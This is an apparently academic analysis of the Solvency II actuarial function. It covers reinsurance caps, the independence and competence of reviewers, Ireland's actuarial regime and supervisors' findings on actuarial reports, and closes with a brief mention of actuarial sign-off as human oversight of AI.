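In the worked reserve example, the insurer had €55.1 million of claims still to pay at the end of 2025. Suppose a reinsurer has agreed to pay 40% of them, or €22.0 million, leaving the insurer with a net cost of €33.1 million. The table compares this contract with and without a €24 million cap on the reinsurer's total payment, in millions of euros.

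| Claims still to pay | Reinsurer pays, no cap | Net cost, no cap | Reinsurer pays, cap of 24 | Net cost, cap of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.1 | 22.0 | 33.1 | 22.0 | 33.1 |
| 60.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| 62.8 | 25.1 | 37.7 | 24.0 | 38.8 |
| 75.0 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 24.0 | 51.0 |

The cap makes no difference if claims match the insurer's estimate, but it takes effect once they reach 60, only 9% above that estimate. The insurer pays 60 cents of each extra euro of claims up to that point and the whole euro after it. If claims rise to 75, the insurer's net cost rises by 17.9 with the cap and 11.9 without it.

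The opinion should give the point at which the cap takes effect and the net cost in at least one scenario beyond it, because describing the contract only as covering 40% of claims would mislead the board. It should also explain what could push claims that high. Here, changing one doubtful assumption is enough, since raising the second-year growth factor from 1.5 to 1.6 brings claims to 62.8. The board would also want to know how the loss would affect the insurer's own funds, and ESAP2 recommends including this effect.

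The cap can also reduce the recovery the insurer should expect today, because the best estimate is an average over possible outcomes and the cap lowers the recovery in the bad ones. Suppose claims have a one in five chance of costing 75 and otherwise cost about 50.1, which still gives an average of 55.1. Without a cap, the expected recovery is 22.0. With the cap, the insurer recovers 24 instead of 30 in the bad case, so the expected recovery falls by 1.2 to 20.8 and the expected net cost rises from 33.1 to 34.3. Staff who took 40% of the best estimate would overstate the recovery, the sort of error that the required analysis of recoverable amounts should reveal.

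The opinion should then set out what the board could do about the cap. According to EIOPA's explanatory text, both opinions need to describe and examine other options. Suppose the reinsurer offers to raise the cap to €30 million for an extra €1.5 million. On the figures above, the additional cover is worth €1.2 million on average. The insurer would therefore pay €0.3 million more than it could expect to get back, in return for avoiding a one in five chance of losing another €6 million. The insurer could also look for an adverse development cover, a contract that pays if existing claims cost more than a set amount. Under the European Commission's amendments, the standard formula for capital requirements will explicitly recognise some of these contracts, which may make them more attractive.

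### Why the board should read the opinions with the reserves

Guideline 50 requires the function to consider how underwriting, reinsurance and technical provisions affect one another when it gives the two opinions. EIOPA notes in its explanatory text that a change in underwriting can alter both the technical provisions and the adequacy of the reinsurance.

Suppose the insurer in the example starts to cover building firms, whose injury claims are larger and take longer to settle. The growth factors it derived from its existing customers will be too low for these firms, so it will underestimate its reserves. The low estimate will also make premiums look sufficient and claims look further below the reinsurance cap than they are. The reinsurance contract may not cover building firms at all. A reviewer who read the underwriting policy as well as the reserves would know about the building firms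 from the start, while one who looked only at the reserves might not notice the new payment pattern for two or three years.

If the function uses the same low claims estimate for reserves, premiums and reinsurance, its findings on all three will be wrong but consistent, so reading them together will not reveal the mistake. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the function has also tested the estimate against something else, such as market data on building firms.

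An actuarial function can also report on the subjects at different times. Lloyd's of London is an insurance market whose members underwrite through groups called syndicates. Thomson and Franken record that its 2016 guidance set a deadline of 27 May for the report sections on technical provisions and 1 November for the two opinions. The later date lets the opinions draw on more recent underwriting, but a syndicate that followed this timetable would need to check in November whether the reserve findings from the spring still held.

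### Whether actuaries should judge commercial decisions

Underwriters may reasonably doubt that an actuary should comment on their work. They know the customers and competitors, and they may accept a low price on one product to keep a client who buys several others. An actuary who works mainly from past claims could mistake this for poor pricing. The working party expected some underwriters to see the actuary as a policeman who reports their failings to the board and adds nothing of value. It also thought insurers' staff might commonly complain that actuaries "lack commercial understanding".

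The actuarial function's opinion informs the insurer's decision but does not make it. EIOPA's explanatory text says that actuaries can offer the board a different perspective from that of the underwriters and the reinsurance team, and that the board uses this information to make its decision. An insurer that wants to enter a new market can still sell at a loss for two years, but the opinion should tell the board how large the loss is likely to be and how uncertain that figure is.

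This answer works well for forecasts, but under the explanatory text, the function should also recommend appropriate strategies when necessary. Recommendations can involve judging how much risk the insurer ought to take. For example, whether to pay €1.5 million to raise the cap depends on how badly the insurer wants to avoid a large loss, because the cover costs more than it returns on average.

The board can settle much of this in advance by stating its risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. Suppose it has decided that the net cost of existing claims should not rise by more than 15 if claims reach 75. The increase is 17.9 under the present contract, with its cap at 24, and 11.9 under the more expensive one, with its cap at 30. The actuary can then report that only the present contract breaches the board's limit. Without such a limit, a recommendation to buy the extra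 cover rests partly on the actuary's own attitude to risk, and the actuary should say so in the opinion.

The function can also be too accommodating. The working party warns against rubber-stamping the other teams' work, but argues that the actuary needs a close working relationship with them. It describes two approaches. In the first, the function uses data and market knowledge to form its view separately from the underwriters, and the board chooses between the actuary's recommendations and theirs. In the second, the function works closely with the underwriters and takes their perspective into account in its opinion. This makes the actuary less likely to misunderstand the business, but the two sides may settle their disagreements before the board hears of them. The function could still inform the board by recording any material disagreement in its report, although Article 272 does not specifically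 require this.

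## The rules on the reviewer's independence and competence

The actuarial function has to judge a calculation that it also coordinates. In the worked reserve example, someone chose a second-year growth factor of 1.5 based on two years of claims. If that person belongs to the actuarial function, the function must tell the board how far to trust a factor that the function itself chose. An actuary in that position may be reluctant to call the factor weak. Even an honest actuary can miss a fault, because someone who overlooked a gap in the data while calculating will probably overlook it again while checking.

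EU law deals with the reviewer's independence only in general terms. Since 2016, Article 268 of the Delegated Regulation has required insurers to keep each key function free from influences that could stop it from working objectively, fairly and independently. The function's staff must also have the authority, resources and access to information they need. The article leaves open whether an actuary's own earlier work counts as such an influence.

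### Calculating and validating in the same function

The most detailed answer is in the explanatory text to Guideline 46, in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015). Coordinating the calculation does not explicitly include doing it, so the insurer may choose who calculates. It must allocate responsibilities clearly and separate them enough for independent validation. The actuarial function may both calculate and validate, but the insurer then needs procedures against conflicts of interest and must be able to demonstrate that the two processes are independent. How much separation it needs depends on the nature, scale and complexity of the risks in the calculation.

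A large insurer could meet this standard with two teams inside the actuarial function. An insurer with two actuaries could have one calculate and the other validate. An insurer with only one would probably have to bring in someone from outside.

However, using two people does not make the processes independent if both rely on the same data or method. A second actuary who recalculated the €55.1 million estimate from the same claims database would get the same answer, because the €2 million of payments missing from the 2025 records would be missing from their data too. They would find the error only by going back to the bank statements. A validator who reruns the chain-ladder method can confirm the arithmetic, but needs a different method or outside data to test whether the method suits the claims.

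EIOPA sets stricter rules for some other checks. Under Guideline 40, internal audit may not perform any operational work. Under Guideline 41, auditors recruited from within the company may not audit work they did themselves during the period under audit. For assets and for liabilities other than technical provisions, the insurer must separate responsibility for designing and applying a valuation method from responsibility for reviewing it. The guidelines on the actuarial function contain no rule as firm as these, although technical provisions are usually an insurer's largest liability.

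The looser rule has some merit. Few people understand a particular insurer's claims well enough to review the estimate, and whoever built the model often knows best where it is weak. A reviewer who took no part in the work may see only what the calculators choose to show. But these are reasons for the calculators to explain their work to the reviewer, not to review it themselves.

Guideline 46 itself requires an insurer to deal with any conflicts of interest that arise from giving the actuarial function extra tasks. For example, a function that also set premiums would later have to give an opinion on whether its own premiums were sufficient. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Guidance for (Re)Insurance Undertakings on the Head of Actuarial Function Role* (2016) applies the same principle to the person in charge, who may be responsible for some of the tasks on which they must give an opinion.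 Under both texts, the insurer must manage the conflict but need not remove it.

EIOPA may soon shorten this guidance. Its *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) covers the governance guidelines, and Hadjistyllis (2026) reports in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* that the revised versions take effect on 30 January 2027. It is not clear whether any of Guidelines 46 to 51, on the actuarial function, will be deleted. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) and Insurance Europe (2026) each responded in a paper titled *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II*, and neither objected to changes to the actuarial guidelines. The Association's only comment on governance was that Guideline 12, on past criminal offences, no longer matches the ten-year period in the amended Directive.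 Insurance Europe complained only that some of the explanatory notes were out of date. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the actuarial guidelines will survive, since both bodies may have thought some deletions harmless.

Insurance Europe also points out that deleting a guideline leaves the legal duty in force. The actuarial function would still have to compare estimates with experience, for example, because Article 272 requires it. The separation of calculation from validation is less well protected, because its detailed wording comes from the explanatory text. Without that text, a supervisor would have to argue from much more general rules.

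### Different people for the four key functions

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) adds Article 41(2a) to Solvency II. From 30 January 2027, insurers will have to appoint different people to carry out risk management, compliance, internal audit and the actuarial function, and each function will have to work independently of the others.

Having separate heads should help the actuarial function because the other control functions also depend on its figures. For example, any capital model that risk management designs needs assumptions about claims. A separate head of risk management might question a mistaken view of future claims, but if one person runs both functions, the mistake can pass from the best estimate into the capital requirement unchallenged.

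However, Article 41(2a) does not separate calculation from validation within the actuarial function. The person who approved the growth factor of 1.5 can still tell the board that it is appropriate.

The article also has wide exceptions. An insurer that meets certain risk-based criteria can notify its supervisor that it is a "small and non-complex undertaking", and it gets that status unless the supervisor objects within a limited period. Other insurers can apply for approval in advance, which the supervisor decides case by case. With either the status or the approval, the person responsible for the actuarial function may also run risk management or compliance, hold any other post in the company, or sit on the board. The insurer must manage potential conflicts properly, and combining the roles must not compromise the person's ability to do the job.

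No exception covers internal audit. This is stricter than the position EIOPA described in 2015, under which an insurer with simple risks could combine internal audit with another key function if a separate auditor would have been unreasonably expensive.

The article lists what exempt insurers may do, and this seems to mean that other insurers may not. If so, the head of the actuarial function at a large insurer could no longer also be finance director or a board member.

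At an exempt insurer, one actuary could calculate the reserves, set the premiums, write the opinion on whether the premiums are sufficient and sit on the board that receives it. Sitting on the board lets the actuary object before the other directors decide, but it also makes the actuary jointly responsible for the company's results. This problem was most acute at Equitable Life, where one person was both chief executive and appointed actuary for part of the 1990s.

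A supervisor with serious concerns about a small insurer's risks can order it to stop using an exception. The grounds include a breach of the capital requirement, the risk of a breach, and ineffective governance. But the capital test will not reliably identify the insurers that most need a separate reviewer, because a best estimate that is too low makes an insurer look better capitalised than it is.

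### The audit of the solvency balance sheet

The same amending Directive adds Article 51a, which requires an outside statutory auditor to audit the balance sheet in each insurer's published annual report on its solvency and financial condition. The auditor describes the work and its results in a separate report, which the insurer must send to the supervisor.

Article 72 also requires auditors to tell the supervisor promptly about any fact or decision likely to lead to any of the serious problems it lists. The actuarial function has no such duty under EU law, even if the directors ignore its warnings, because Articles 48 and 272 only require it to report to the board.

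In countries where national law already authorised registered actuaries to audit technical provisions on 28 January 2025, they may continue to do that part of the audit. They must follow binding standards that cover at least audit practice, independence and internal quality controls, and they have the same duty to alert the supervisor.

The technical provisions are on the balance sheet, so the audit will cover the estimate that the actuarial function has judged. It will also cover the amounts the insurer expects to recover from reinsurers, but not the function's opinions on whether the underwriting policy is sound or the reinsurance adequate. The audit is also a limited test of the estimate. If 55.1 and 62.8 are both defensible, an auditor can accept the lower figure this year and a similarly low one next year without finding a material error.

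Small and non-complex insurers need no such audit unless their member state extends the requirement to them. The same is true of captives, which insure only the risks of their own corporate group. A small insurer can therefore have an actuary with several conflicting jobs and no outside auditor of its solvency balance sheet. A larger insurer that gets approval to combine functions still needs the audit, unless it is a captive.

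### Ireland's named actuary and outside review

Ireland's supervisor, the Central Bank of Ireland, requires considerably more. Its *Domestic Actuarial Regime and Related Governance Requirements under Solvency II* (2018) sets rules that insurers must follow as a condition of their authorisation, and an insurer that breaks them may face an administrative sanction. This text was still current in July 2026, when the bank proposed changes in its *Consultation on refinements to the domestic actuarial regime* (2026). The consultation closed on 20 October, and a feedback statement is to follow.

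First, the insurer must appoint a head of actuarial function, and the Central Bank must approve the candidate beforehand. In EIOPA's view, EU law does not require prior approval for people nominated to key functions, although member states may ask to be notified in advance. The Irish head is responsible to the board for all of the function's tasks, even if a team does the work. At insurers in the Central Bank's High Impact category, the head must also be an employee, not an outside consultant. An employee probably knows the business better, but also depends on the insurer for a salary.

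Each year the head signs an opinion on the technical provisions, which is due at the Central Bank on the same date as the insurer's annual figures. A standard form sets out the amounts for each line of business, before and after reinsurance. The head states that the provisions comply "in all material respects" with Solvency II, that the calculation is reliable and adequate, and that the data and methods are appropriate. The form has space for key limitations, reliance on other people's work and recommended improvements.

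In the worked example, the head would have to sign an opinion on the €55.1 million figure. They should also disclose that the third-year growth factor rests on a single year of claims. The supervisor would then know about this weakness and could act on it, even if the directors had ignored it. The head would still be an insider judging work they may have led, so signing does not remove the conflict of interest, but it does give them a personal reason to be careful.

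The head must also write a report to the board that supports the opinion. Among other things, the report must describe any material data problems that the insurer could not resolve and distinguish deviations due to chance from those that cast doubt on the assumptions. It must also include any concern that the insurer is relying on a hidden cushion in its technical provisions, for instance when it calculates its capital requirement. A best estimate should not contain such a cushion. The head must normally present the report to the board in person, at least in summary, at the same time as the opinion, and present the full version within two months of sending the opinion to the Central Bank.

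An outside actuary reviews the technical provisions, the actuarial opinion and the actuarial report. This peer review must take place at least every two years for High Impact insurers, every three for Medium High and every five for Medium Low. Insurers in the lowest impact category are exempt. The reviewer may not be an employee of the insurer or have helped prepare the figures. If the insurer has outsourced the calculation or the role of head of the actuarial function, the reviewer must come from a different firm. The board has to consider what other services the reviewer or their firm has sold to the insurer, and whether the reviewer used to work there. If the Central Bank is not satisfied that the reviewer is independent, it can require the insurer to appoint someone else.

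The reviewer has to form an independent view of the technical provisions and assess whether the head's conclusions are reasonable. The Central Bank expects the reviewer to recalculate the provisions for material types of non-life business. For other business, a reviewer who does not recalculate them must explain why. At the two higher impact levels, the reviewer also examines whether the head's analysis of uncertainty is complete and how much the figures depend on expert judgement. In the worked example, a reviewer with market data on third-year payments might challenge the factor of 1.1. The board should tell the Central Bank about any material issues and either explain what it will do or justify doing nothing. This partly makes up for the weak follow-up rules in Article 272.

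An insurer may use the same reviewer, or others from the same firm, for no more than three reviews in a row. At a High Impact insurer reviewed every two years, a new firm must take over in the sixth year after the first review. At a Medium Low Impact insurer reviewed every five years, the minimum frequency, the first firm can remain until year 15. Under the 2018 text, the first firm can also return after a single review by another firm.

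High Impact non-life insurers also need a reserving committee that meets at least quarterly. Its members include the heads of underwriting, finance and the actuarial function, the executive responsible for claims and at least one independent non-executive director. Where relevant, the committee must record whether a change in claims handling has saved money or only altered the timing of payments. The estimate in the example of faster settlement depended on this distinction. The committee has to discuss such changes with the actuarial function before they distort the figures for several years.

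The 2026 proposals would tighten some of the rules on independence. According to *Central Bank Consults on Revised Domestic Actuarial Regime for Irish (Re)Insurers* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, the head of the actuarial function would have to report directly to the board or one of its committees on actuarial matters. An insurer that had used one firm for three reviews would have to use other firms for at least the next three before returning to it. The proposed text also drops a provision that lets insurers below the High Impact level use a reviewer from their own corporate group.

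| Document | Author | Recipients under the 2018 rules | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on technical provisions | Head of actuarial function | Central Bank, every year | Must also address compliance with EIOPA's guidelines |
| Supporting report | Head of actuarial function | Board, every year; Central Bank on request | Central Bank receives it routinely |
| Peer review report | Outside actuary | Board, every two, three or five years; Central Bank on request | Central Bank receives it routinely |

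Other changes would loosen the regime. KPMG's *Summary of Consultation Paper 171 on the Domestic Actuarial Regime* (2026) explains that, with the board's agreement, a reviewer's second and third reviews could concentrate on selected aspects of the technical provisions. Guidance would list eight areas that such a review should cover at a minimum. The expectation that the reviewer recalculates material non-life business would also move from the rules to the guidance. A narrower second review makes sense if little has changed, but it gives the board a say in which parts of the estimate the reviewer examines. The reviewer's report would at least have to explain the choice.

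### Competence, removal and professional discipline

A reviewer needs enough knowledge to find errors as well as the freedom to object to them. Article 48 of Solvency II requires the people who carry out the actuarial function to have knowledge of actuarial and financial mathematics that matches the insurer's risks, and relevant experience with professional and other standards. It does not require them to belong to an actuarial association. Article 42 adds a general test of qualifications, experience and integrity for people in key posts.

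EIOPA applies this test to everyone who performs a key function, although the insurer only has to notify the supervisor about the person responsible for the function. Several respondents to its consultation thought the scope of the test was too broad. EIOPA replied that, in its experience, the qualifications of management are an important factor in whether an insurer succeeds or fails.

The competence test is weaker when an insurer outsources the actuarial function. The insurer must name one of its own people to oversee the provider, and that person must be fit for the role but doesn't need the same qualifications as the actuaries who do the work. A small insurer's board may therefore receive an outside actuary's report through an employee who could not have produced it and may struggle to challenge it.

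Under the amended Article 42, supervisors must have the power to make an insurer remove a person who no longer meets the test. This protects policyholders from an incompetent actuary, but nothing in the amended article stops managers from replacing a competent one whose estimates they dislike. They must give the supervisor their reasons whenever the person responsible for the function changes, so a supervisor can ask questions if that happens twice in three years.

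The profession also has its own rules, including ESAP2's recommendation to disclose conflicts of interest, although ESAP2 does not bind every actuary. National associations, not the Actuarial Association of Europe, discipline individual actuaries. A disciplinary finding can follow an actuary to their next job, which gives them a reason to resist pressure from their current employer. But a wrong estimate is not in itself misconduct. It may take years to learn that a figure was too low, and longer to show that the actuary had no reasonable basis for it.

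Ireland currently links these two systems by requiring the head of the actuarial function to belong to a recognised association. The Central Bank proposes to drop this rule, according to William Fry. It would still approve each candidate and could hold them to its own standards of fitness and probity, so the loss in competence might be small. But an actuarial association cannot discipline non-members, who would have less to lose professionally by giving way to management.

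### The safeguards from weakest to strongest

The list below ranks the safeguards by how much each one makes the check independent of the people who produced the estimate. The ranking is a judgement about the design of the rules, and evidence of how they work in practice could change the order.

1. **Separating calculation from validation inside the function.** Both sides can answer to the same head, the insurer largely decides how much separation is enough, and the detailed text is not binding.
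2. **Professional standards and discipline.** These come from outside the insurer, but they do not reach every reviewer and usually take effect long after the board has used the figure.
3. **Competence tests and the power of removal.** The supervisor can enforce these. They make a mistake less likely, but a highly competent actuary can still be unwilling to criticise their own estimate.
4. **Different people for the four key functions.** This gives the estimate more potential critics within the company. The exceptions are wide, and the actuarial function still reviews its own work.
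5. **A signed opinion sent to the supervisor.** The judge is still an insider, but managers and directors can no longer keep the stated limitations to themselves.
6. **The audit of the solvency balance sheet.** An outsider with a duty to alert the supervisor examines the figure every year, though without covering underwriting policy or the adequacy of reinsurance.
7. **A review by an outside actuary who recalculates the main reserves.** The reviewer has the same expertise as the head, must assess the head's conclusions and can produce a competing number.

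Whether the audit or the actuarial review is the more useful check depends on how often each happens. A Medium Low Impact insurer in Ireland may go five years between actuarial reviews, long enough for a fast-growing company to build up a large shortfall, so an annual audit could protect its policyholders better. In both cases, the insurer engages the outsider, who cannot put their own figure on the balance sheet.

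## What supervisors and actuaries report about the function in practice

These safeguards help only if supervisors enforce them and actuaries use them. Most of the evidence on this comes from supervisors who questioned one another or read the actuaries' reports, and from actuaries and directors who described their own work. This evidence can show whether insurers follow the rules and which faults recur, but not whether the function has made reserves more accurate, because nobody compared these insurers with similar ones that had no actuarial function.

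### How supervisors oversee the key functions

The broadest exercise was EIOPA's *Peer Review of Key Functions*, which covered the supervisors of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). All of them completed a questionnaire, and the reviewers then visited eight supervisors and held 30 conference calls. The reference year was 2016, the first year of Solvency II, but the review also covered earlier preparatory work. EIOPA examined how supervisors judged whether insurers had filled their key functions properly and how far they relaxed the rules for small insurers, but it did not test the quality of any actuary's work.

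According to EIOPA (2018), the review team included staff from the national supervisors, so supervisors were partly judging their peers. But for the first time, EIOPA named the supervisors in its published findings, which made vague criticism harder.

In almost every country, some insurers had put one person in charge of two key functions. The most common pairs were the actuarial function with risk management, and risk management with compliance. Small insurers did this most often, but some large ones did too, and EIOPA wanted supervisors to challenge such cases more strongly. From January 2027, Article 41(2a) will allow these pairs only at exempt insurers.

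In nearly every country, some heads of the risk management, actuarial or compliance functions also had operational tasks, so they helped run the business they were supposed to control. In the usual cases, the head of compliance was also legal director, or the head of risk management was also finance director. Supervisors described such cases as rare or occasional, but several lacked a full overview of their market, so the true number may be higher.

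In half the countries, the head of one key function worked under the head of another or under the head of an operational department. EIOPA accepts this if the subordinate has a direct, "unfiltered" line to the board and the insurer deals with conflicts of interest, including those over pay. For example, the head of the actuarial function might work for the finance director, who decides their bonus. If the actuary's report also goes through the finance director, the board may never learn of a weak assumption in the reserves.

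Most supervisors assessed the head of a key function when the insurer notified them of the appointment. If they had doubts, they generally discussed them with the insurer instead of issuing a formal decision. This may solve problems quickly, but it leaves no public record of how often supervisors objected or insurers gave way. Several supervisors had not systematically assessed people appointed before 2016.

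EIOPA recommended actions to 18 supervisors in eight areas. Many of these supervisors appear in more than one row of the table, and Bulgaria's appears in six.

| Area | Supervisors | Example of a recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| General approach to key functions | 7 | Judge insurers by the nature, scale and complexity of their business, not mainly by market share (Poland) |
| Heads of key functions who sit on the board | 6 | Check that the other directors can challenge them (Belgium, Czech Republic) |
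| Combining key functions other than internal audit | 5 | Assess conflicts of interest where the actuarial function does risk management's work (Czech Republic) |
| Combining internal audit with other work | 5 | Keep internal audit apart from operational functions (Luxembourg) |
| Key functions placed under another head | 5 | Guarantee a direct reporting line to the board (Belgium, Estonia, Greece, Norway, Slovakia) |
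| Operational tasks | 4 | Find out how common these combinations are in the national market (Malta) |
| Fitness | 3 | Assess the heads of all key functions, not only the actuarial one (Luxembourg) |
| Outsourcing | 3 | Learn more about insurers' outsourcing and challenge it (Finland) |

Radmore reports in *EIOPA report on peer review of key functions* that, by 2021, 12 of the 18 supervisors had fully carried out the recommendations they were given and six had done so in part. EIOPA concluded that supervision of the people in these posts had improved. The follow-up is reasonable evidence that supervisors changed their procedures, although some had begun to do so before the findings came out. It is much weaker evidence about actuaries, because a supervisor can satisfy EIOPA by tracking more closely who holds which post, without any actuary becoming more willing to criticise a reserve.

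### What actuaries and directors think of the function

Actuaries seem to have worried less about conflicts of interest than the legislators did. For *Application of the Solvency II Actuarial Function to general insurance firms*, a working party surveyed British actuaries in February and March 2014, almost two years before Solvency II applied. It put 16 questions on a survey website and advertised them through the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body. It did not control who answered or how many times. The 43 respondents came in roughly equal numbers from small, medium and large insurers, and about 80% described themselves as chief or senior actuaries. The results show what some experienced actuaries thought, but with so few respondents, all of them volunteers, they are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

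| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can an actuary combine compliance work for the function with a more commercial role? | 36 of 43 agreed |
| Can one person lead the actuarial and risk functions without conflicts becoming an issue? | 27 of 43 agreed |
| Would you be comfortable delegating the function's work to qualified underwriters? | 20 of 42 would |
| Should the function concentrate on the statutory minimum? | 15 agreed, 14 disagreed, 12 did neither |
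| Are practising certificates a good idea for those responsible for the function? | 17 said yes, 24 no |
| Have you produced a report you believe fully complies? | 6 of 41 had; 18 had made no significant progress |

The answer on underwriters is awkward because the function has to judge the underwriting policy. But the question did not distinguish between tasks, so some respondents may only have wanted underwriters to supply information. Respondents were also unsure about the two opinions, on underwriting and reinsurance. Of the 40 who answered the question on underwriting, 25 knew the rules but not how to meet them, and the figures for reinsurance were almost the same.

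By June 2018, actuaries had practical experience of the function. That month, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British insurers, held three roundtables with Lloyd's, the Institute and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets technical standards for British actuaries. More than 100 people attended, all heads of actuarial functions or non-executive directors. *Hot Topics* (Orr, Kirk and colleagues, 2018) summarises the discussions.

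Several participants said that boards often spent little time on the actuary's papers. Some saw the actuarial function report as a document for the regulator that came too late to affect decisions and mostly repeated what the directors already knew. Repetition is not necessarily a fault, because an actuary who warned the board in March should still record the warning in the annual report. Lateness is a more serious problem, especially for the opinion on underwriting.

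Actuaries also complained that they received little feedback and sometimes felt unable to challenge the underwriters. But participants valued the actuary's independent opinion on underwriting and reinsurance, and thought boards benefited from seeing reserves, underwriting and reinsurance together. They also suggested a log of open issues and progress on each, which would make up for the lack of a follow-up duty in Article 272. The PRA helped to run the meetings, so people may have held back their worst experiences, and the summary omits how many participants held each view.

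### Faults in the actuaries' reports

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Feedback on Actuarial Opinions on Technical Provisions* (2017) reviews the signed opinions and supporting reports of 26 insurers for the end of 2016. The Central Bank found the reports generally good and in line with the Irish rules, but the opinions less satisfactory. Some heads of actuarial function wrote in the opinion that they had not relied materially on other people's work, then discussed many such reliances in the report. Most reports had a section on recommended improvements, but only three opinions did.

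This weakens the signed opinion as a safeguard. In the worked reserve example, the head could tell the directors that the third-year factor was poorly supported and still send the supervisor an opinion on the €55.1 million that did not mention it. The Central Bank's 2026 proposal to collect the supporting report every year would largely solve this problem, because the supervisor could then compare the report with the opinion.

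In Britain, PRA staff spent about a year reading actuarial function reports from non-life insurers. James Orr, the PRA's chief actuary for general insurance, reported the results in a letter to the insurers' chief actuaries, *General insurance Actuarial Function Reports* (2018). He wrote that many insurers needed to improve before they fully complied with Solvency II. The letter doesn't give the number of reports or a count of each fault, so it shows which faults the PRA noticed but not exactly how common they were.

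| Subject | Irish review | British review |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Inadequate record of how the head checked the data | Many reports did not fully deal with the limitations of the data |
| Uncertainty | Generally weak; few insurers estimated the effect of their simplifications | Many reports lacked a full analysis of uncertainty or of sensitivity to the main risks |
| Experience | Few reports separated chance from trend | Reports often compared only the claims provision with experience |
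| Recommendations | Material ones often missing from the opinion | Not always clear to the board |

The two supervisors examined different insurers and found similar faults, so the faults probably don't stem from one country's rules. The British finding on experience is the most troubling. The claims provision covers events that have already happened, while the premium provision covers future events under policies already sold. The accuracy of the premium provision therefore depends more on whether managers are right that the business will be profitable. An actuary who never compares past premium provisions with actual results can't tell whether managers have been too optimistic.

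Most British reports stated clearly whether the technical provisions were adequate and reliable, but some omitted the analysis behind this conclusion. Many did not show how the figures had been validated. Many also did not explain how independent the work was, so directors could not tell whether the report's author was assessing their own estimate or a colleague's.

Orr found the opinions on underwriting uneven. Some actuaries made their own estimates of future claims and expenses and compared them with the business plan. Others only checked whether results were on target, which is a poor test if the plan and the reported results use the same low estimate of claims. Some insurers had tested several possible reinsurance contracts but had not tested how the one they chose would perform if a reinsurer got into difficulty or the cover ran out. According to KPMG, the Central Bank of Ireland proposes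 to stop expecting the head of the actuarial function to recommend alternative reinsurance structures. Actuaries would then have more time to test the existing contract, but the board would hear less about what it could buy instead.

Some of these faults have persisted. The FRC's *Actuarial Monitoring Programme* reported in April 2025 on a pilot review that began in September 2023. Participants submitted work on insurance and pensions, including actuarial function reports. The FRC found the documentation consistently better in insurance than in pensions, and attributed this to the stricter regulation of insurers. But some actuaries who validated or oversaw other people's work did not show how they had satisfied themselves that the inputs were sound. Such validators could miss the unrecorded payments in the worked example.

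Ireland's draft guidance, as described by KPMG, also repeats two requests the Central Bank made in 2017. It would have the head of the actuarial function comment on how broad and robust the data checks were, and estimate the effect of material expert judgements. Many heads may still leave these out, or the Central Bank may only be moving an old expectation from a letter into its guidance.

None of these reviews of reports establishes that a reserve was right. The FRC's *Technical Actuarial Standards Application Review*, which describes the reviews the FRC now carries out, states that its staff do not validate the data, assumptions, calculations, models or judgements. They would have no reason to fault a well-documented report on the €55.1 million even if the claims went on to cost €73.2 million. Actuaries also take part by agreement, and those who expect to do badly are less likely to come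 forward.

### Optimism in the reserves

The PRA came closer to testing the estimates themselves when it examined the reserving files of some London Market insurers, which cover large and specialised business risks. It concentrated on liability cover because it already had concerns about that business, so the findings do not describe insurers in general.

For recent policies, an insurer often starts from an expected loss ratio, the share of premiums it expects claims to use up. *Joining the dots* (Orr, 2018) found that these ratios for recent years were in some cases 30% below past experience. If claims had historically used up 80% of premiums, a ratio 30% lower would be 56%, so on €100 million of premiums the insurer would expect claims of €56 million instead of €80 million.

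The insurers usually explained that they had dropped unprofitable customers or changed the terms of their policies, so they left the bad years out of the calculation. This can justify a lower estimate, but some of them assumed an improvement that newer claims did not support. Others assumed that customers were reporting claims sooner. Assuming that claims arrived one year earlier cut reserves by 20% in some cases, and Orr wanted credible analysis behind any such change. The worked example of faster settlement raised the same difficulty.

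The PRA concluded from talks with insurers and from actuarial function reports that in some cases the function offered too little challenge or lacked independence. Some reserving actuaries had adopted loss ratios from the pricing team or the business plan without examining them much. When they did disagree with the underwriters, the board did not always hear about it. The chief actuaries had a more favourable view of their own role. At a PRA forum in July 2018, attended by more than 80 people, the general view was that the function could both carry out work and oversee it while staying independent enough.

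The PRA has examined reserving several times. Orr's *Feedback from recent PRA reserving reviews* (2019) discusses its work that year on motor insurance and on claims handlers' estimates for individual cases. The PRA's *Follow up to the letter* (2023) deals with how insurers responded to an earlier letter on reserving and capital models. *PRA writes to financial lines insurers over claims reserving*, in the trade publication Liability Risk and Insurance, describes another letter, to insurers that cover risks such as lawsuits against company directors. The PRA found that insurers still gave too much weight to the chance that claims would turn out well, even as the claims got worse, a bias it had criticised a year earlier.

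By January 2026 the concern had spread to capital. Truran and Khan (2026) warned in *Insurance Supervision* that some insurers' internal models assumed future underwriting would go much better than the insurers' record suggested. Such a model can understate the capital an insurer needs. They also expected falling prices to put pressure on reserves, and called on boards to challenge management's assumptions.

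Eight years after the PRA's first letters, British insurers still have trouble with optimistic assumptions, so an actuarial function evidently does not reliably prevent them. The function may still have reduced the problem. This might not show in supervisors' reports, because supervisors look hardest where they suspect a problem and seldom publish examples of an actuary who talked a board out of a bad estimate. Finding out would require comparing insurers' reserves with what they later paid.

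### Actuarial sign-off on AI systems

In 2026 the Actuarial Association of Europe proposed using the function for human oversight of AI. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight, among other duties, for high-risk systems, which include those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission consulted on guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. *The Value of Consultation* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) explains that the association asked the Commission to recognise sign-off under the Solvency II actuarial function as meaningful human oversight. Insurers could then use a control they already have instead of building a second one.

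The association also argued that established actuarial methods, which people configure by hand and can inspect, should generally not count as high-risk AI. EIOPA seems to take a similar view. Hadjistyllis describes an EIOPA letter of 13 April 2026 as consistent with this argument, but does not cite EIOPA in support of the sign-off proposal.

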